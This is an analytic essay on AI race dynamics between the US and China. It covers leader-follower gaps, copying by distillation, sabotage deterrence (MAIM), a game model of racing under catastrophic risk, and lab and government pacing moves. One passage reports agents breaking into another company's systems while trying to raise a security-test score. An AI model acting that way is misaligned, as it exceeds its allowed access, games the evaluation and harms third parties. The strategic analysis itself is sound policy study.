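A country with a seven-month lead produces about 1% more than its follower if output doubles every 30 years, roughly the recent pace. It produces 50% more if output doubles every year, and 128 times as much if output doubles every month.

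Some of Davidson's critics therefore think that a head start of a few months in an intelligence explosion would be enough, perhaps even for a small country. They argue that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product would be obsolete before a rival had worked out how to make it. Leaks would also be rarer, because AI systems would do the research and few people would know the details.

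Those who expect diffusion to keep the leader from pulling further ahead reply that the followers would have AI systems too. An AI system that can design a machine from scratch should be able to design one more easily from a working example. If copying speeds up as much as invention, L shrinks along with d and the leader gets no further ahead. Companies with rare skills could also bargain for a share of the gains. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with the runner-up.

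The case for a short head start is more convincing for software than for factories. If the United States had a quarter of the world's machines and buildings, it would have to triple its stock to match everyone else's combined, even if theirs stayed the same. That takes about 1.6 doublings, so to finish within six months, each doubling would have to take less than four months. Davidson estimates that a doubling would take about a year just after AI systems became able to do all human work, though doublings could become faster as the systems improved.

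He also works out how a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it bought $1 trillion of machines and buildings and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion held elsewhere. He considers this unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries and found that new inventions now reach poor countries much sooner than before. They also found that the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. A lagging country could thus obtain the leading country's AI models within months and still take many years to use them widely across its economy.

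### The gap between AI leaders and followers in 2026

American companies have led in AI throughout the recent boom. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier.

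Other measures suggested that the lead had almost gone. MeriTalk reported that Stanford's AI Index had the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6%, the smallest it had recorded, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the top American models at building the visible parts of websites.

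That headline was premature. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind at offensive hacking. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to prepare a model for. The lead over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, widened from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

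Followers stay this close partly by copying. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The estimate is rough because evidence on distillation is scarce.

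However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a company that immediately understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

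American companies have begun to block this kind of diffusion themselves. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. That cost is low compared with that of the export bans in Davidson's scenario, but the defences close only one channel, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code an AI agent writes and the actions it takes, which are useful for training even without the agent's reasoning.

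Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chips. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it would benefit from weaker competitors. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a lead in models is illusory if another country can copy or steal them overnight. In his view, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, enough to run nine times as many AI workers even if both countries had equally good models.

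Davidson's leader would need more than computing power. China makes almost a third of the world's manufactured goods, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how China gains from using open AI models throughout its factories. Controls on chips do little to prevent that, and they may matter less over time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the United States will stay ahead if an intelligence explosion comes soon, but says China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s, when China might make enough advanced chips of its own.

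Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, as she recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The answer can't be a fixed number of months, because the value of a lead depends on the speed of growth.

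## Sabotaging a rival's AI project before it pulls ahead

A country that sees a rival heading for a decisive lead in AI might launch a preventive strike to disable the project before it succeeds. Its motive would be the commitment problem, since the rival can promise to share the benefits of superhuman AI, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it has the technology.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

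*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed turning this motive into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by physical attack. Since every state expects this, none should try.

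The proposal is partly a forecast that states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, policy can only affect how stable the threats are.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that nobody could miss, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, because a state that already had a decisive strategic advantage could probably prevent it. A saboteur therefore has to see the project in time, know when to act, be able to stop it, and avoid starting a war.

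### Whether the threat would work

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* challenges the assumption that rivals can see each other's progress. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether it is serving customers or training a more powerful model, and better software leaves no trace outside. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could make this estimate because Anthropic had let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

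A foreign government would need spies to learn as much. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to use them, and AI companies employ thousands of people who might talk. Even a moderate chance of being caught could be enough to deter a government.

States would also have to agree on what triggers an attack. Fully automated AI research is the obvious candidate, but companies approach it gradually. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a spectrum that runs from AI systems writing code to filter data, which they have done for years, to systems that build their own successors with no human involvement. A vague threshold can still deter, because a cautious government will stay well below it. But it also makes a rival more likely to attack a project that its owner thought was ordinary.

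Even a successful attack might achieve little. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear war destroys cities, whereas sabotage mostly destroys equipment that a rich country can replace. The owner of a trained model can also keep copies elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme. Supporters of sabotage can reply that a delay is enough if it brings the rival to negotiate, and that the saboteur can strike again. But if sabotage delays a country with a seven-month lead by eight months, its rival moves ahead, and the former leader then has the same reason to attack.

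The last assumption is that the conflict stays limited, although the most likely opponents, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and that uncertainty about when to strike would encourage miscalculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, starting with espionage and covert interference, and build data centres far from cities. Remote data centres would reduce deaths from an attack, but they might also make an attack more tempting, as less destructive wars are in Powell's model.

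Hendrycks and Khoja give good reasons to doubt that rivals would simply watch an AI project pull ahead. These reasons make attempts at sabotage more believable, but they give much weaker support for expecting a stable peace.

### How acceleration shortens the warning

Suppose a rival first notices a project when its capability is W, and the project gains a decisive lead at H. If capability doubles every d, the rival has

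warning time = d × log₂(H/W)

The table assumes that H is 32 times W, or five doublings. The last column shows how far below its uninterrupted level the project would be after a three-month interruption.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Shortfall after a three-month interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 16% |
| 3 months | 15 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 5 months | 88% |

Acceleration makes an interruption more damaging, which strengthens the threat of sabotage, but only if the saboteur acts in time. If noticing, deciding and acting take six months in total, a saboteur facing monthly doublings is already too late when it sees the first clear sign. It would have to rely on earlier, weaker evidence.

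Weak evidence produces false alarms. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and some early sign appears in 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Then only about a third of the projects that show the sign are real bids, so a government that always acted on it would mostly sabotage harmless projects. Governments that know this might hesitate, and a project's owner could count on that.

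### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, argues that the risk of superhuman AI escaping control is not a strong enough reason for both sides to slow down. He first circulated the paper's model in December 2025.

Two countries can each deploy artificial general intelligence. With probability π it works as intended and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them deployed it. The country that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are

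leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better than following if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

however large D is. But deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys only if

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. If I = 1, π = ½, S = 0, D = 100 and V = 50, the leader loses 26 on average and the follower 50, so each country prefers to lead, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first unchanged.

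In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that waits keeps the status quo, because the threat of retaliation also restrains its enemy. All the damage a war would do is therefore a reason not to strike first. In Tan's AI race, waiting offers no protection. If the rival's AI works, the rival takes everything, and if it fails, both countries suffer the catastrophe.

When the winner takes all (S = 0), Tan's condition for a first nuclear strike has exactly the same form as the second threshold above. The contrast therefore comes entirely from what each model assumes a rival will do if a country waits. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys in that case. Waiting then has an expected cost of q(1 − π)D, and leading is better if

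V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

The table gives this threshold for V, again with I = 1 and π = ½.

| Cost of catastrophe, D | Rival certain to deploy | Rival 90% likely to deploy | Rival certain to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 102 | 1,002 |

The cancellation is exact only in the "certain to deploy" column. Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter greatly. This may explain why Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, whose earlier model Tan discusses, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They let both countries choose whether to race at all, and found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan instead models countries that are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

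The winner-takes-all assumption matters less than the treatment of timing. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the first threshold would rise only from 2 to 4, and D would still cancel. Tan lets AI become safer as research continues, but compares leading with following at a single moment. The comparison therefore leaves out any safety research that a rival completes while a country waits.

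Mistrust makes the race worse. A country that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D times the difference in probability. If D is 100 and the difference is ten percentage points, going first is worth an extra 10, or ten times the investment, so the country would deploy even an AI with no economic value. Both countries can believe that their own AI is more likely to be safe, though at most one can be right.

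MAIM is an attempt to reduce q. A country can safely wait if it trusts its ability to stop a rival or can verify that the rival has stopped voluntarily.

### Verified limits and shared gains

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

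The main missing tool is verification. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees, as regulators sometimes do in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Such evaluators could answer much of the objection about observability, but only in countries that admit them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends developing verification technology now for agreements between governments that distrust each other.

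Choosing what to limit is also difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but note that a developer could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" could score worse on ordinary text and still be extremely capable. The measure also misses improvements made after the initial training.

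Accurate monitoring can provoke a race. Tan expects it to calm both sides while neither is close to success, since a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. But if monitoring shows that the leader is about to finish, the country behind may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Information that would let a saboteur act in time could also set off this rush.

Tan therefore combines verification with a treaty to share the gains. If the follower's share were exactly half, nobody would gain by going first. To delay deployment until it benefits both countries together, the share has to be

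S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

or 49.5% in the example with D at 100. The winner would have to give away almost half of an enormous prize, and would have to be made to do so after it had become the stronger party. Tan's other remedy avoids that problem by taking a deposit before deployment, which a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global. A smaller one would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

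### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can also slow down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months.

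Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its other research, so the effect on AI progress is probably much smaller than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and proposed a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Both waits are meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A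 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that outsiders saw neither the original starting date nor any evidence of the new one. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic's October filing to sell shares had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. A rival government deciding whether to race would want better evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune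 (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

A leader that slows down alone may lose less of its lead than it fears. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would also slow down somewhat if American ones did, because they learn so much from American models. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

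Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's plan is a temporary pause by both countries, with elaborate checks against cheating. A Semafor columnist wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale.

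The events of 2026 partly contradict Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not slow the race. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei later cited the breach as a reason to slow down. But companies responded only with short delays that they controlled themselves.

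### What governments have done

President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to combine coordination with tight controls on the chips China can buy.

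On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also creates no common government auditor or testing method.

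China's top diplomat said in 2026 that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global organisation for AI cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A government could use the hotline to explain that a failure at a rival's data centre was not an attack, but neither government would learn from it how close the other was to a decisive lead.
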